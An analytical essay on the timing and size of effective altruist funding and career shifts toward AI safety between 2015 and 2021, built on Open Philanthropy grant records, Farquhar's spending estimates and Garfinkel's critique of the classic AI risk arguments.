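# How fast effective altruist money and careers moved toward AI safety, 2015 to 2021, and whether the written arguments came first

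## Background: the movement, its institutions and the question of timing

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to choose the causes, charities and careers that do the most good. Seventeen people setting up an umbrella organisation in Oxford agreed on the name on 3 December 2011. One of them, the philosopher William MacAskill, later wrote the closest thing the movement has to a formal definition. *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (MacAskill, 2019) describes an intellectual project, working out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time, and a practical project, acting on the answer. "Good" here provisionally means wellbeing, with everyone's wellbeing counting equally.

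Timing matters because of that definition. People who say they compare the options and follow the reasoning ought to have the comparison written down, preferably before most of the money goes out. Between 2015 and 2021 the movement shifted part of its money and many of its members' careers into AI safety, meaning work to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI through technical research or governance. Some people inside the movement came to suspect that the written reasons had lagged behind this shift.

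### How the movement ranks causes

A cause area is a broad problem that money or careers can go to, such as global poverty or farm animal welfare. Luke Muehlhauser's *Four focus areas of effective altruism* (2013) listed the movement's cause areas roughly in order of size and visibility: poverty reduction, "meta" work (building up the movement and researching its priorities), the far future, and animal suffering. AI appeared only under the far future, through two organisations. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute studied existential risks (risks of human extinction or a comparably permanent loss), and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute worked towards a "Friendly AI" that would benefit future people.

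A post on the movement's online forum, *Why do effective altruists support the causes we do*, traces the movement's choice of causes to three groups of beneficiaries, which are people alive now, non-human animals, and conscious beings who do not exist yet. Each group leads to a cause given one further assumption. If the worst-off are usually the cheapest to help, concern for living people leads to extreme poverty. If relieving pain is more effective than adding pleasure, concern for animals leads to reducing their suffering. If permanent changes matter more than temporary ones, concern for future beings leads to existential risk. Longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, gives future beings most of the weight because there could be so many of them. Advanced AI then becomes a candidate cause once there is a plausible case that it could permanently ruin the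 future.

To become a high-ranking candidate it has to do well in a comparison. 80,000 Hours, the movement's main career-advice organisation, sets out its method in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. It splits the quantity of interest into three factors:

good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share of the problem solved ÷ proportional increase in resources) × (proportional increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

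When the three factors are multiplied, the middle terms cancel, leaving the good done per extra unit of resources. 80,000 Hours calls the factors scale, solvability and neglectedness. Because they vary so widely between problems, it scores them logarithmically, so two extra points mean a factor of ten and the scores are added rather than multiplied. By its figures, global health receives about $300 billion a year and work on factory farming under $100 million, which makes factory farming over 1,000 times more neglected, worth more than six points. On scale, ending extreme poverty scores 14, the same as cutting the risk of extinction by 1%, and a 10% cut scores 16.

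Neglectedness greatly raises the priority of AI risk. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on the long-run effects of AI, estimated in his talk *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* that probably fewer than a hundred people in the world worked on AI safety and governance with the very long run in mind in 2018. The 80,000 Hours rubric gives a field with a hundred full-time workers a neglectedness score of 8 and a field with a million a score of 0, a gap that represents a 10,000-fold difference. A problem that so few people work on can outrank poverty even if catastrophe is fairly unlikely.

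According to 80,000 Hours, malaria causes about 2.7% of the world's ill-health, and a scale score for malaria can start from that number. No comparable number exists for a catastrophe that has never happened, so its score has to be based on argument. 80,000 Hours also calls the exchange rates between its yardsticks extremely uncertain. AI's ranking therefore depends much more than malaria's on the quality of the argument behind it.

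### The institutions and their records

Open Philanthropy, the largest EA-aligned funder, grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, which researches charities that help people in extreme poverty, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017) and was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Coefficient Giving (2025) reports giving over $4 billion on behalf of Tuna and Moskovitz, and dates the start of its AI safety work to 2015. It says it compares causes by importance, neglectedness and tractability, which are the three factors above under slightly different names. Most of the evidence about money comes from its grants.

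80,000 Hours publishes a ranked list of pressing problems and advises people individually. It has ranked risks from AI first since 2016, according to its *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025). The Centre for Effective Altruism began in 2011 as the umbrella for 80,000 Hours and the giving pledge group Giving What We Can, according to its own history, *About CEA*. It runs the EA Global conferences, supports local groups and maintains the forum where members debate.

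The EA Survey asks people who identify with the movement about their backgrounds and the causes they favour. The research organisation Rethink Priorities has run it since 2014, according to its funding appeal, *2024 version of the EA survey*. Because anyone can answer, MacAskill treats the results as only suggestive. That is about right, since the survey reaches people who are willing to fill in a long form about effective altruism.

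### The charge

Garfinkel's talk at EA Global London in 2018 is the best-known version of the charge that the movement committed to AI too early. Only about 5% of Open Philanthropy's grants went to AI risk, he said, and most survey respondents put some other cause first. But 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism were presenting AI careers as especially promising, people were changing jobs, and AI had become part of the community's culture. He thought it was a good time to ask whether the original reasons for focusing on AI still held.

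Garfinkel began with what he called the intuitive argument, which says that the future matters most, technology will change it greatly, and AI looks likely to change it more than other technologies, so working on AI must be a good way to shape the future. He accepted most of the premises but doubted that the conclusion followed. An Englishman in 1780 who foresaw the importance of industry would still have had little idea how to act on it in a way that would foreseeably help people today. Working on a big change is a way to shape the future only if the outcome is still open and people can influence it.

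More specific arguments for working on AI also have gaps. Garfinkel considered three: that AI might make war between great powers more likely, that early decisions about it might lock in bad institutions or values, and that powerful systems might cause accidents so severe that civilisation never recovers. Most of the published writing concerned these existential accidents, and there was little of it, mainly Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays and a handful of shorter pieces by others. Much of it predated the rise of deep learning, the method behind nearly all recent AI. Many people had dismissed the argument, but hardly any sceptical experts had written a point-by-point rebuttal.

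Garfinkel also proposed a warning sign he called justification drift, in which people's interest in a cause stays constant while their reasons for it change. This can indicate motivated reasoning, where people reach a conclusion first and then find arguments to support it. When asked whether he had seen any justification drift, he cited himself. Concern about accidents had drawn him to AI, but by 2018 he gave relatively more weight to the risk of war. He had also met technical researchers who used to worry about a sudden explosion of machine intelligence and now worried about accidents for reasons that didn't depend on one.

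Tom Adamczewski's *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019) found the same change in the literature. It showed that *Superintelligence* relied on a sudden jump in one system's abilities, while newer arguments dropped the jump or dropped accidents altogether. Proponents of the newer arguments had generally worked them out in less detail, which is awkward for the movement because new reasons should ideally be at least as well developed as those they replace.

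Drift in reasons proves little by itself, though. People also change their reasons when they learn something, and Garfinkel allowed that his own change of emphasis might have been sensible. A community's reasons can also drift without any member's reasons changing, if newcomers arrive with different views. One reader suggested this when Garfinkel took questions in a July 2020 forum thread, *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode* ("AMA" stands for "ask me anything").

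He was there to discuss his interview with 80,000 Hours, which had just come out as a podcast and transcript. In the transcript, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), he made the complaint more specific. He said the older arguments were worked out but had holes, while the newer ones, which he found more appealing, amounted to a couple of recent blog posts. If the whole case depended on those posts, he said, he would not feel comfortable urging millions of dollars and large numbers of careers into the field. Garfinkel recorded the interview about a year before its release, so it describes the literature as of 2019.

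The interview also offers an explanation of how a movement proud of its reasoning could have let this happen. Some readers noticed gaps but assumed that someone more expert had filled them, perhaps in a private document. Others took the wide acceptance of the arguments as a sign that somebody had vetted them. Howie Lempel, the 80,000 Hours adviser who conducted the interview, compared the result to an information cascade, in which each person relies on everyone else's apparent confidence. He admitted that when he read Garfinkel's work, he could not understand how he had missed these problems in a book that had changed so many people's lives. The subject also made errors hard to pin down. Garfinkel compared it to Zeno's paradoxes of motion, whose conclusion everybody knew was false for over two thousand years before anyone could say clearly what was wrong with the reasoning.

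Despite these criticisms, Garfinkel thought that AI safety and governance stood "head and shoulders above most areas" a person could choose, and Lempel and colleagues introduce him as a supporter of the field's continued expansion. His estimate of the chance of an existential accident had fallen roughly tenfold, but he thought the conclusion could still be true even if the arguments for it were flawed. In the 2020 thread he put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe within a century at 0.1% to 1%, which he considered ample reason to do a lot of work on the problem. He observed that the world had spent more on making and marketing the 2017 film *The Boss Baby* than it had ever spent on long-term AI safety and governance research, and he thought it should spend at least five times what the film cost. He would not, however, urge a biologist drawn to pandemic prevention to switch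 to AI.

So Garfinkel's criticism is more about how the movement made its decisions than about where the money and people went. He wrote in the thread that "something went wrong, epistemically", but in the same answer he said he was not confident the movement had given AI too much money or talent, because so few people had worked on it in 2017. The bet on AI could be right even if nobody had checked the reasons for it. The movement should still want to know whether that happened, because it will make later decisions with the same habits.

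### Turning the charge into a test

Memory is a poor guide here, because participants in the thread remembered the same period differently. Garfinkel recalled that a few years earlier people had wondered whether a doctorate in machine learning was worth starting, since advanced AI might arrive before they finished. A colleague who had moved in the same circles remembered nobody seriously suggesting this, and thought the main views of 2020 were already visible in 2016. A third researcher had heard it said, and wondered if it was a difference between California and Europe. Another reader suggested, more usefully, that they stop debating the community's state of mind and look at how much money had gone to AI and how many people had changed careers.

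Testing the charge that way requires two series of dates. The first covers commitments, meaning observable acts that tie up resources, such as a grant, a top ranking or a career change. The second covers written justifications, meaning public texts that explain why AI risk deserves priority in enough detail for others to check and criticise, along with any detailed criticism that followed. Comparing the two series shows which came first.

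Whether the written arguments came first depends heavily on which writings and which movements of money or careers one counts. Suppose a foundation takes up the risk of supervolcanoes. In 2010 somebody publishes a four-page blog post about the risk. The foundation makes its first grant, of $50,000, in 2012. A long, careful book appears in 2014, and a $5 million grant follows in 2015. In 2017 a geologist publishes the first detailed critique of the book.

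| What counts as justification | Commitment = first grant of any size (2012) | Commitment = first $5 million grant (2015) |
|---|---|---|
| Any public text (2010) | Justification first, by two years | Justification first, by five years |
| A detailed public case (2014) | Commitment first, by two years | Justification first, by one year |
| A detailed case that has met detailed criticism (2017) | Commitment first, by five years | Commitment first, by two years |

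All six cells cover the same events. A defender of the foundation would cite the blog post and the large grant, a critic would cite the geologist and the small grant, and each could make a true statement about who moved first. To avoid picking definitions that favor one side, a report has to fix them before looking at the dates and then show how the answer changes under other definitions. For AI, the middle row matches the definition of written justification above, while the bottom row is closer to what Garfinkel wanted, since he complained about missing criticism as well as missing arguments. What counts as "detailed criticism" is also open to dispute. When Garfinkel suggested that the community had failed to notice important problems with the classic arguments until recently, a longtime participant in the debate objected that he and others had raised such problems for years in posts and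 comments on the LessWrong forum.

Justification drift, in which the reasons for supporting a cause change over time, makes it harder to pair texts with commitments. A text can justify only the commitments that people made for the reasons it gives. If the foundation made its 2018 grants because of a new worry about volcanic ash and crop failure, and the 2014 book covered only lava, the book doesn't justify those grants even though it came first.

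The two series don't capture private reasoning. Garfinkel said repeatedly that many arguments for AI risk existed only in people's heads or in unpublished documents, and a funder may well have read a draft, or talked with its author for months, before signing anything. The series can show whether outsiders had anything to check at the time, which is the part of the charge that outsiders can judge.

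The size of a commitment matters as well as its timing. The foundation's $50,000 in 2012 might have paid for the research that became the book, so it would be unreasonable to expect the book to come first. Garfinkel wanted the movement to put considerable resources into finding out whether the risk was real. He objected to treating the question as settled, and committing large sums and many careers, before anyone had worked out the structure of the argument.

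## Grant records: how much money went to AI safety each year

Grant records show when the sums that worried Garfinkel became large. Analysts count the money as either awards or spending, which are easy to mix up. An award is the full value of a grant, dated to when the funder makes it. Spending is the money people use in a given year. If a foundation signs a five-year, $5 million grant in December 2016, a table of awards lists $5 million in 2016 and nothing afterward. A table of spending lists almost nothing in 2016 and about $1 million in each of the next five years. Awards are therefore better for dating a funder's commitment, and spending is better for estimating how much work went on.

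### Spending by the whole field, 2014 to 2017

Sebastian Farquhar made an early estimate of AI safety spending for the Centre for Effective Altruism's blog, and AI Impacts also published it as *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). He added up the budgets of organisations working explicitly to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines. The totals were $1.75 million for 2014, $3.28 million for 2015 and $6.56 million for 2016, and he forecast $10.5 million for 2017.

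The 2014 total consists of two budgets, about $0.95 million at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and $0.8 million at the Future of Humanity Institute. Spending nearly doubled in 2015 because MIRI grew and a few company researchers started working on safety. By 2016 more than fifty organisations had an explicit safety programme, though many were single university projects costing a few tens of thousands of dollars a year. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk, paid for most of the academic work.

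Farquhar's estimates for the years after 2014 rely partly on guesses. To estimate spending at DeepMind, Google Brain and OpenAI, he asked researchers how they and their colleagues divided their time, and assumed that each full-time researcher cost $300,000 a year, including overheads and computing. The three companies accounted for about $1.6 million of the 2016 total, or a quarter. He warned that a researcher who left a poorly funded non-profit for OpenAI would cost roughly ten times as much in his figures without necessarily having ten times the impact. He assumed that recipients of the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants spent none of the money that year, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later. He called the 2017 data "a very loose guess". About a tenth of that forecast is an assumed $1 million for the Center for Applied Rationality, which trains people in reasoning and hadn't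 yet published its plans for the year.

### Open Philanthropy's awards

Open Philanthropy's grants for AI risk rose much more abruptly. By year of award, they totaled $1.19 million in 2015, $6.56 million in 2016, $43.2 million in 2017 and $81.7 million in 2021, the highest of the seven years.

The totals for 2018 to 2020 can be worked out backwards from a regression. Grilo (2022), in *Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, fitted a straight line to the seven yearly totals from 2015 to 2021, in 2020 dollars, and the published results fix the three missing years. A fitted line always passes through the average of the data at the middle year, here 2018. Grilo's line, projected forward to 2025 and stripped of his inflation allowance, stands at about $96 million. Going back seven years at his slope of $9.34 million a year gives an average of about $31 million, so the seven years sum to roughly $216 million.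 Take away the four known totals, converted to 2020 dollars, and $84 million is left for the other three. The slope supplies a second condition and the scatter around the line a third. With a, b and c standing for 2018, 2019 and 2020 in millions of dollars:

a + b + c ≈ 84

b + 2c ≈ 91

(a − 31)² + (b − 31)² + (c − 31)² ≈ 1,890

The only solution without a negative year is about $7 million for 2018, $63 million for 2019 and $14 million for 2020. In the dollars of the time, the 2019 figure is about $62 million and the other two round to the same amounts. Because Grilo rounded his projections, the 2018 figure could be anywhere from about $2 million to $10 million, while the other two could be off by only a few million. Two grants from early 2019 add up to $57.7 million, which is consistent with that year's figure.

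In millions of dollars:

| Year | Spending, whole field (Farquhar) | Open Philanthropy awards | Largest known award or gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1.75 | none | – |
| 2015 | 3.28 | 1.19 | 10 from Elon Musk to the Future of Life Institute |
| 2016 | 6.56 | 6.56 | 5.6 from Open Philanthropy to a new centre at Berkeley |
| 2017 | 10.5 (forecast) | 43.2 | 30 from Open Philanthropy to OpenAI |
| 2018 | – | about 7 | – |
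| 2019 | – | about 62 | 55 from Open Philanthropy to a new centre at Georgetown |
| 2020 | – | about 14 | – |
| 2021 | – | 81.7 | 665 in cryptocurrency to the Future of Life Institute |

The two entries for 2016 are identical by coincidence, because they count different money. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016) records an award of $5,555,550 to the computer scientist Stuart Russell's new centre, which is 85% of the funder's $6.56 million total for the year. Farquhar's $6.56 million consists mainly of $1.75 million at MIRI, $1.6 million at the companies and $1.2 million at two linked Oxford groups. It includes only about $50,000 for the Berkeley centre, which had barely opened.

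In 2017, Open Philanthropy awarded four times as much as Farquhar forecast the whole field would spend. Both figures can be right, because most of the awarded money was for later years and much of it was for things Farquhar did not count as safety work.

### The grants that shape the curve

The $30 million to OpenAI in March 2017 was about 70% of that year's total. Open Philanthropy (2017) described it as general support, paid at $10 million a year for three years. The grant also put Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, on OpenAI's board, where he would help oversee its safety and governance work. In the same announcement, Open Philanthropy wrote that most of OpenAI's work at the time was on advancing the state of the art in AI, and it justified the grant more by the partnership than by the work the money would fund. Farquhar put OpenAI's own spending on safety at around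 $0.45 million a year.

The grant was a large commitment to the cause by the movement's largest funder, but counting it as safety research would badly overstate how much research there was. Without it, the 2017 total falls to $13.2 million, and 2019 becomes the first year in which Open Philanthropy awarded more than $20 million.

The 2019 total has the same problem. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2019) records $55 million awarded in January of that year, nearly nine-tenths of the annual figure. The grant funded CSET, a new Washington think tank, for five years. Open Philanthropy said the grant was large partly because a new centre needs a long commitment. CSET studies security and emerging technology and planned to start with AI, so a strict count of funding for work on catastrophic AI risk would include only some of this money.

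Open Philanthropy gave CSET more money in August 2021. Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* (2021) lists $38.92 million over three years, a little under half of that year's total. CSET announced an increase of $42 million. The $3 million gap may come from a difference in what each side counted, and it suggests how inexact these records can be even when both parties to a grant publish a figure.

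These three awards, to two organisations, total $124 million, about 57% of the roughly $216 million that Open Philanthropy awarded for AI safety from 2015 to 2021. The peaks in the table fall when it signed these agreements.

The Berkeley grant is much smaller. Some later accounts give its length as two years, but the funder's page and the recipient's announcement (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2016), which are more reliable, both give five. The mistake probably comes from a forecast on the funder's page, where Open Philanthropy gave a 50% chance that "two years from now" the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation in the field. Over five years the grant comes to $1.1 million a year. Russell expected the centre could spend between $1.5 million and $2 million in its first year if fully funded, and about $7 million a year later on.

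### Spreading the awards over their terms

Dividing each multi-year award over the years it covers gives a rough picture of the money available each year. Eight awards have published terms: OpenAI, the two CSET grants, the 2016 Berkeley grant and the four described here. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017) records $3.75 million for MIRI over three years, and Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) records another $2.65 million over two. In 2021 Open Philanthropy renewed its support for the Berkeley centre with $11.96 million over five years. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2021 Class* (2021) lists about $1 million over five years to support four doctoral students.

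The calculation pays each award in equal yearly instalments, starting in the year of the award, and leaves all other awards where they were. In 2019, for instance, Open Philanthropy's money consists of:

- $11 million, the first fifth of the CSET grant
- $10 million, the last third of the OpenAI grant
- $1.3 million and $1.25 million from the two MIRI grants
- $1.1 million from the Berkeley grant
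- about $4.4 million in smaller awards

That makes $29 million, against $62 million in the raw series. Doing the same for every year gives, in millions of dollars:

| Year | Awards as recorded | Awards spread over their terms |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2016 | 6.6 | 2.1 |
| 2017 | 43.2 | 21.8 |
| 2018 | about 7 | about 19 |
| 2019 | about 62 | about 29 |
| 2020 | about 14 | about 27 |
| 2021 | 81.7 | about 56 |

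In the raw series, Open Philanthropy's giving falls by more than 80% in 2018 and by more than 75% in 2020. In the spread series, it falls by only around 10% in each of those years. Overall, the spread series jumps in 2017, levels off, and jumps again in 2021. It assigns about $58 million of the money awarded by 2021 to 2022 and later.

Stephen McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (updated 2025) also attributes the swings in Open Philanthropy's yearly figures to large multi-year grants. It quotes an estimate from 80,000 Hours that the movement spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019, and one from the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the world's 2020 budget for making AI less dangerous at $10 million to $50 million. The spread figures, which cover Open Philanthropy alone, are easier to reconcile with the 2019 estimate than the $62 million of awards is.

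The spread series is probably too high for 2021, at $56 million, because many of that year's smaller awards probably ran for several years too. It also divides awards into equal instalments for simplicity, but a new centre hires slowly, and CSET, whose award arrived in August, cannot have used a full year's worth of it that year.

The spread series also includes the OpenAI money. Without it, the 2017 total drops to about $12 million and the 2018 total to about $9 million, and 2020 is the first year above $20 million. Open Philanthropy's giving to AI safety therefore first became large in 2017, 2019 or 2020, depending on how one counts. A later comparison with the dates of the written arguments should account for that range, because the literature is young enough for three years to matter.

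### Grilo's regression

Grilo's straight line rises by $9.34 million a year, with a standard error of $4.88 million, and accounts for 42% of the variation between years (R² = 0.42). The p-value is 0.114. Grilo took this to mean 90% confidence that annual giving had grown, and projected giving of $105 million in 2025 and $170 million in 2030.

Open Philanthropy gave more to AI safety in 2021 than in 2015, but seven uneven annual totals are weak evidence of a steady rise that could be projected forward. The regression slope divided by its standard error is 1.91, with only five degrees of freedom because the regression fits a slope and an intercept to seven points. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about $3 million a year to a rise of about $22 million a year, so it includes both no growth and growth at more than twice the estimated rate.

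The interval assumes that each year's total scatters normally and independently around the line, but the grant sizes give reason to doubt this. After a reader questioned their distribution, Grilo tested the sizes for normality. They failed the test overwhelmingly but were compatible with a lognormal distribution, in which a few grants are far larger than the typical one. With sizes distributed this way, a year's total depends mostly on whether it includes one of the very large grants.

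If Open Philanthropy had signed the August 2021 CSET grant in January 2022 instead, the slope would drop from $9.3 million to about $5.4 million a year, R² would drop to about 0.23, and the p-value would rise to about 0.27. CSET would have received the same money, and no one's view of AI risk would have changed.

The spread series fits a straight line much more closely, with a slope of about $8 million a year and an R² of 0.85. This doesn't confirm a steady trend, because the closer fit comes partly from the method. Spreading an award divides its money among several neighbouring years, which makes those years resemble each other whether or not the underlying giving was steady.

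The p-value also doesn't mean what Grilo took it to mean. If there were no trend and the assumptions about scatter held, chance alone would produce a slope at least this far from zero, in either direction, about 11% of the time. That isn't the probability that there is no trend, so subtracting it from 1 doesn't give the probability of growth.

If the fitted slope had been exactly zero, the p-value would have been 1, and Grilo's rule would have given 0% confidence that giving had grown and 0% confidence that it had shrunk. Using the same rule, he reported 50% confidence that the average grant had become smaller, based on a p-value of 0.54 and a fitted line that explained 0.4% of the variation.

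Calculating the probability of growth also requires a judgement about which slopes were plausible before looking at the data. If we treat all slopes, up or down, as equally plausible and accept the assumptions about scatter, the probability of a rising trend is about 94%, higher than Grilo's figure. But the assumptions about scatter are the weak part, so this percentage is not much of an improvement.

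Extended to 2023, the trend line implies awards of roughly $80 million, but McAleese estimates that Open Philanthropy gave about $46 million to AI safety that year. One year cannot refute a trend in data this uneven, but the gap is a reason not to rely on the projection of $170 million for 2030.

### Money from other donors

In 2015, Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, more than eight times what Open Philanthropy awarded for AI safety that year. Most of the money reached researchers later, so Farquhar's spending figures for 2015 include little of it. It paid for much of the academic work that appeared in 2016. Musk's gift belongs in any total for the field, but it is poor evidence of what the effective altruism movement had decided.

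The Long-Term Future Fund, which pools donations and regrants them, opened in 2017. *Timeline of AI safety* reports that it began to make grants more regularly in 2018, picked up its pace in 2019 and shifted towards individuals in 2020. McAleese puts its total giving to AI safety since it opened at only about $10 million, with a median grant of $25,000, compared with $257,000 at Open Philanthropy. But $25,000 can pay for someone to spend a few months retraining, so the fund matters more for the movement of careers than its total suggests.

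Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave first through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and from 2019 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. His grants rose to between $15 million and $20 million in 2021, much of it for AI safety. *Timeline of AI safety* attributes the rise mostly to a pledge he had made in 2020 and to the higher price of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, which made him richer. The increase is therefore not evidence of a new judgement about AI.

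Other gifts in 2021 came from the same boom. An anonymous donor gave MIRI $15.6 million, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave it $4 million. The Future of Life Institute received a cryptocurrency donation valued at $665 million, about three times everything Open Philanthropy awarded for AI risk from 2015 to 2021. McAleese leaves this gift out of the chart of yearly funding. That is reasonable for a series meant to date the movement's decisions, since one windfall would dwarf every other year. The 2021 total is around $120 million without the gift and nearly $800 million with it, so anyone quoting a total should say whether it is included.

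Adding the donors' totals together also risks counting money twice, because donors fund each other. About half of the Long-Term Future Fund's money comes from Open Philanthropy, so McAleese subtracts those grants. In Farquhar's estimates, the Oxford centre for AI strategy received money from both Musk and Open Philanthropy through the Future of Life Institute. Farquhar tried to count each dollar once, but said there was enough regranting that he might not have succeeded.

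### Faults in the records

Tags cause the largest errors. Open Philanthropy labels each grant with a focus area, and some areas are part of others, so a grant can have both "Longtermism" and "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" as tags. The website showed both, but the downloadable spreadsheet kept only one. A commenter on *Historical EA funding data*, a 2022 tally of grants across the movement, concluded from the spreadsheet that Open Philanthropy had given only $1.8 million to AI in the first eight months of that year. The compiler replied that a single March grant of over $13 million had both tags on the website but only "Longtermism" in the spreadsheet.

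Grilo found only three grants tagged as AI in the spreadsheet, compared with 107 on the website, and used the website's labels. With the spreadsheet's tags, a linear fit over the same seven years shows AI risk funding growing by about $3.1 million a year, a third of Grilo's figure, and "Longtermism" funding growing by $8.8 million a year. Anyone who downloaded the spreadsheet in 2022 and sorted it by focus area would have concluded that the shift toward AI was slow.

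Tags can also be wrong in smaller ways. In a 2025 listing of grants, Open Philanthropy filed $885,000 for AI safety research at the University of Texas at Austin under "Global Catastrophic Risks". Another grant to the same university, for research on AI safety and computational complexity, had the AI tag but no amount. A search for the AI tag would miss the first grant, and a total would count the second as zero. Both entries date from after 2021, but nothing suggests that earlier ones were more reliable.

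Late entries distort the totals for the most recent years. *Historical EA funding data* used the database as it stood around August 2022, when Open Philanthropy had published grants up to about June. It estimated the full year by scaling up the January-to-June total, based on the share of money granted in those months in earlier years. This correction is sensible for a funder that gives at an even pace, but it could be badly wrong for one that puts half of a year's money into a single August grant. The backlog for 2015 to 2021 has presumably cleared by now, so the delay mainly affects analyses written at the time, including Grilo's.

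Published grant amounts can also change later. Open Philanthropy revised the amount of the 2021 Berkeley renewal in April 2024, and it warned that the cost of the 2021 fellowships was an estimate because future tuition fees and exchange rates were uncertain. Correct totals of the same grants, calculated a few years apart, can therefore differ slightly, but not by enough to change the shape of the curve.

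Grant databases also leave out what AI companies spend on safety from their own funds. McAleese estimated this by guessing the size of each company's safety team, multiplying by a typical salary and doubling the result to cover other costs. The estimate for DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Conjecture together was $32 million a year, with a range from $19 million to $54 million. That would be a large addition to any year in the table, but it applies to the period after 2021, since Anthropic was founded in 2021 and Conjecture in 2022. Farquhar's figures for the companies end with a forecast of about $2.1 million for 2017, so neither estimate covers 2018 to 2021.

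## AI safety as a share of effective altruist giving

Open Philanthropy's yearly awards for AI safety rose steeply between 2015 and 2021, but its giving to most other causes rose too. We need AI safety's share of total giving to tell whether the movement turned toward AI or simply grew. Several people have tried to estimate this share, but they disagree about what to count as AI safety giving and what to include in the total.

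### Todd's estimate for 2019

The most detailed estimate of AI safety's share of effective altruist giving is in 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the organization, worked out the figures in early 2020, called them extremely rough and did not check them with the funders.

| Cause area | Share of 2019 giving | $ millions |
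|---|---|---|
| Global health | 44% | 185 |
| Farm animals | 13% | 55 |
| Biosecurity | 10% | 41 |
| AI safety | 10% | 40 |
| US policy with near-term benefits | 8% | 32 |
| Community building, rationality and cause prioritisation | 6% | 26 |
| Science | 5% | 22 |
| Remaining catastrophic risks, including extreme climate change | 3% | 11 |
| Remaining near-term work | under 1% | 2 |
| Remaining long-term work | under 1% | 1.8 |
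| All causes | 100% | 416 |

About $260 million of the total comes from Open Philanthropy's grants database. Todd averaged the grants for 2017 to 2019 so that large multi-year awards would not distort the result. He added $80 million that GiveWell had tracked from other donors, and another $20 million because GiveWell thought it was undercounting its influence by about that much.

Todd guessed the remaining $59 million, about a seventh of the total. He tallied the medium-sized longtermist and community-building donors he knew of and rounded up to $30 million. The movement's pooled animal fund had received $9 million, against $11.6 million for its long-term and community-building funds, so he applied the same ratio to his $30 million and got $23 million for animal welfare. He allowed $5 million more for global health and $1 million for climate and mental health.

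Open Philanthropy's AI awards averaged about $37 million a year over the three years, which leaves only $3 million of Todd's $40 million AI figure for everyone else. That looks low, though Todd made minor adjustments to the database figures, so the split may be different. If $10 million more of his $30 million belonged under AI, AI's share would be 12%.

Two grants, to OpenAI and CSET, account for about $28 million of the yearly average for AI, and without them AI's share drops to 3%. Todd concluded that it wasn't fair to say AI dominated effective altruism. He was clearly right about money in 2019, when global health received more than four times as much as AI, but the movement's people were spread very differently across causes.

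### Why the other estimates differ

Garfinkel said in 2018 that 5% of Open Philanthropy's grants went to AI, which could mean 5% of the number of grants or of the dollars. If he meant all the dollars to date, the figure is too low. AI awards through 2017 came to $51 million, which would be 5% of about $1 billion, and Open Philanthropy had given far less than that.

In 2018, Open Philanthropy recommended "well over $100 million" in grants, plus about $70 million for GiveWell's charities, according to *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019* (Karnofsky, 2019). AI received about $7 million, which was under 7% of the total without the GiveWell money and under 4% with it.

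The result would have been quite different a year earlier. In *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018*, Karnofsky again gives a total of well over $100 million, plus about $90 million for GiveWell's charities. AI awards of $43.2 million could have been more than a third of the total without GiveWell's charities, and up to 23% of the total with them. The share varied enough between years that quoting a single year can make AI look like either a leading cause or a minor one.

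In *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, McAleese avoids this by adding up all the years, and finds that about $336 million of Open Philanthropy's $2.8 billion, or 12%, went to AI safety. Todd's inputs imply about 14% for 2017 to 2019. Both figures are higher than Garfinkel's 5%, but this is weak evidence that the share rose, because the $55 million CSET grant came three months after Garfinkel spoke.

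Tyler Maule's 2022 tally, *Historical EA funding data*, covers more funders and a longer period. He found $2.6 billion in grants since 2012, about 63% of it for global health. His summary groups AI with other catastrophic risks in a longtermist category, so it doesn't give a separate share for AI.

Maule's 63% and Todd's 44% for global health are compatible. Maule sorted Open Philanthropy's 25 focus areas into broad causes by his own judgement and left out the roughly 20% of its money that fitted none of them, such as grants for criminal justice reform. He also added no guesses for donors whose giving is undocumented. Removing US policy and the $59 million of guesses from Todd's figures raises global health from 44% to about 55%. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the years covered, since GiveWell was moving large sums to global health before Open Philanthropy gave much to other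 causes.

### A growing budget

According to Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017*, Open Philanthropy recommended under $20 million of grants in 2015 and over $100 million in 2016. Its AI awards rose more than fivefold, but dividing them by these totals gives similar shares, about 6% in 2015 and 6.6% in 2016. Because the totals are only bounds, the 2015 figure is a minimum and the 2016 figure a maximum, so AI's share could have fallen.

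We can split the increase into a part due to the larger budget and a part due to AI's larger slice of it:

increase in AI money = (old share × increase in budget) + (increase in share × new budget)

If the totals were exactly $20 million and $100 million, AI's awards rose by $5.4 million. Growth in the funder's budget accounts for $4.8 million of that, and the increase in AI's share accounts for the other $0.6 million. On these figures, almost no money moved from other causes to AI.

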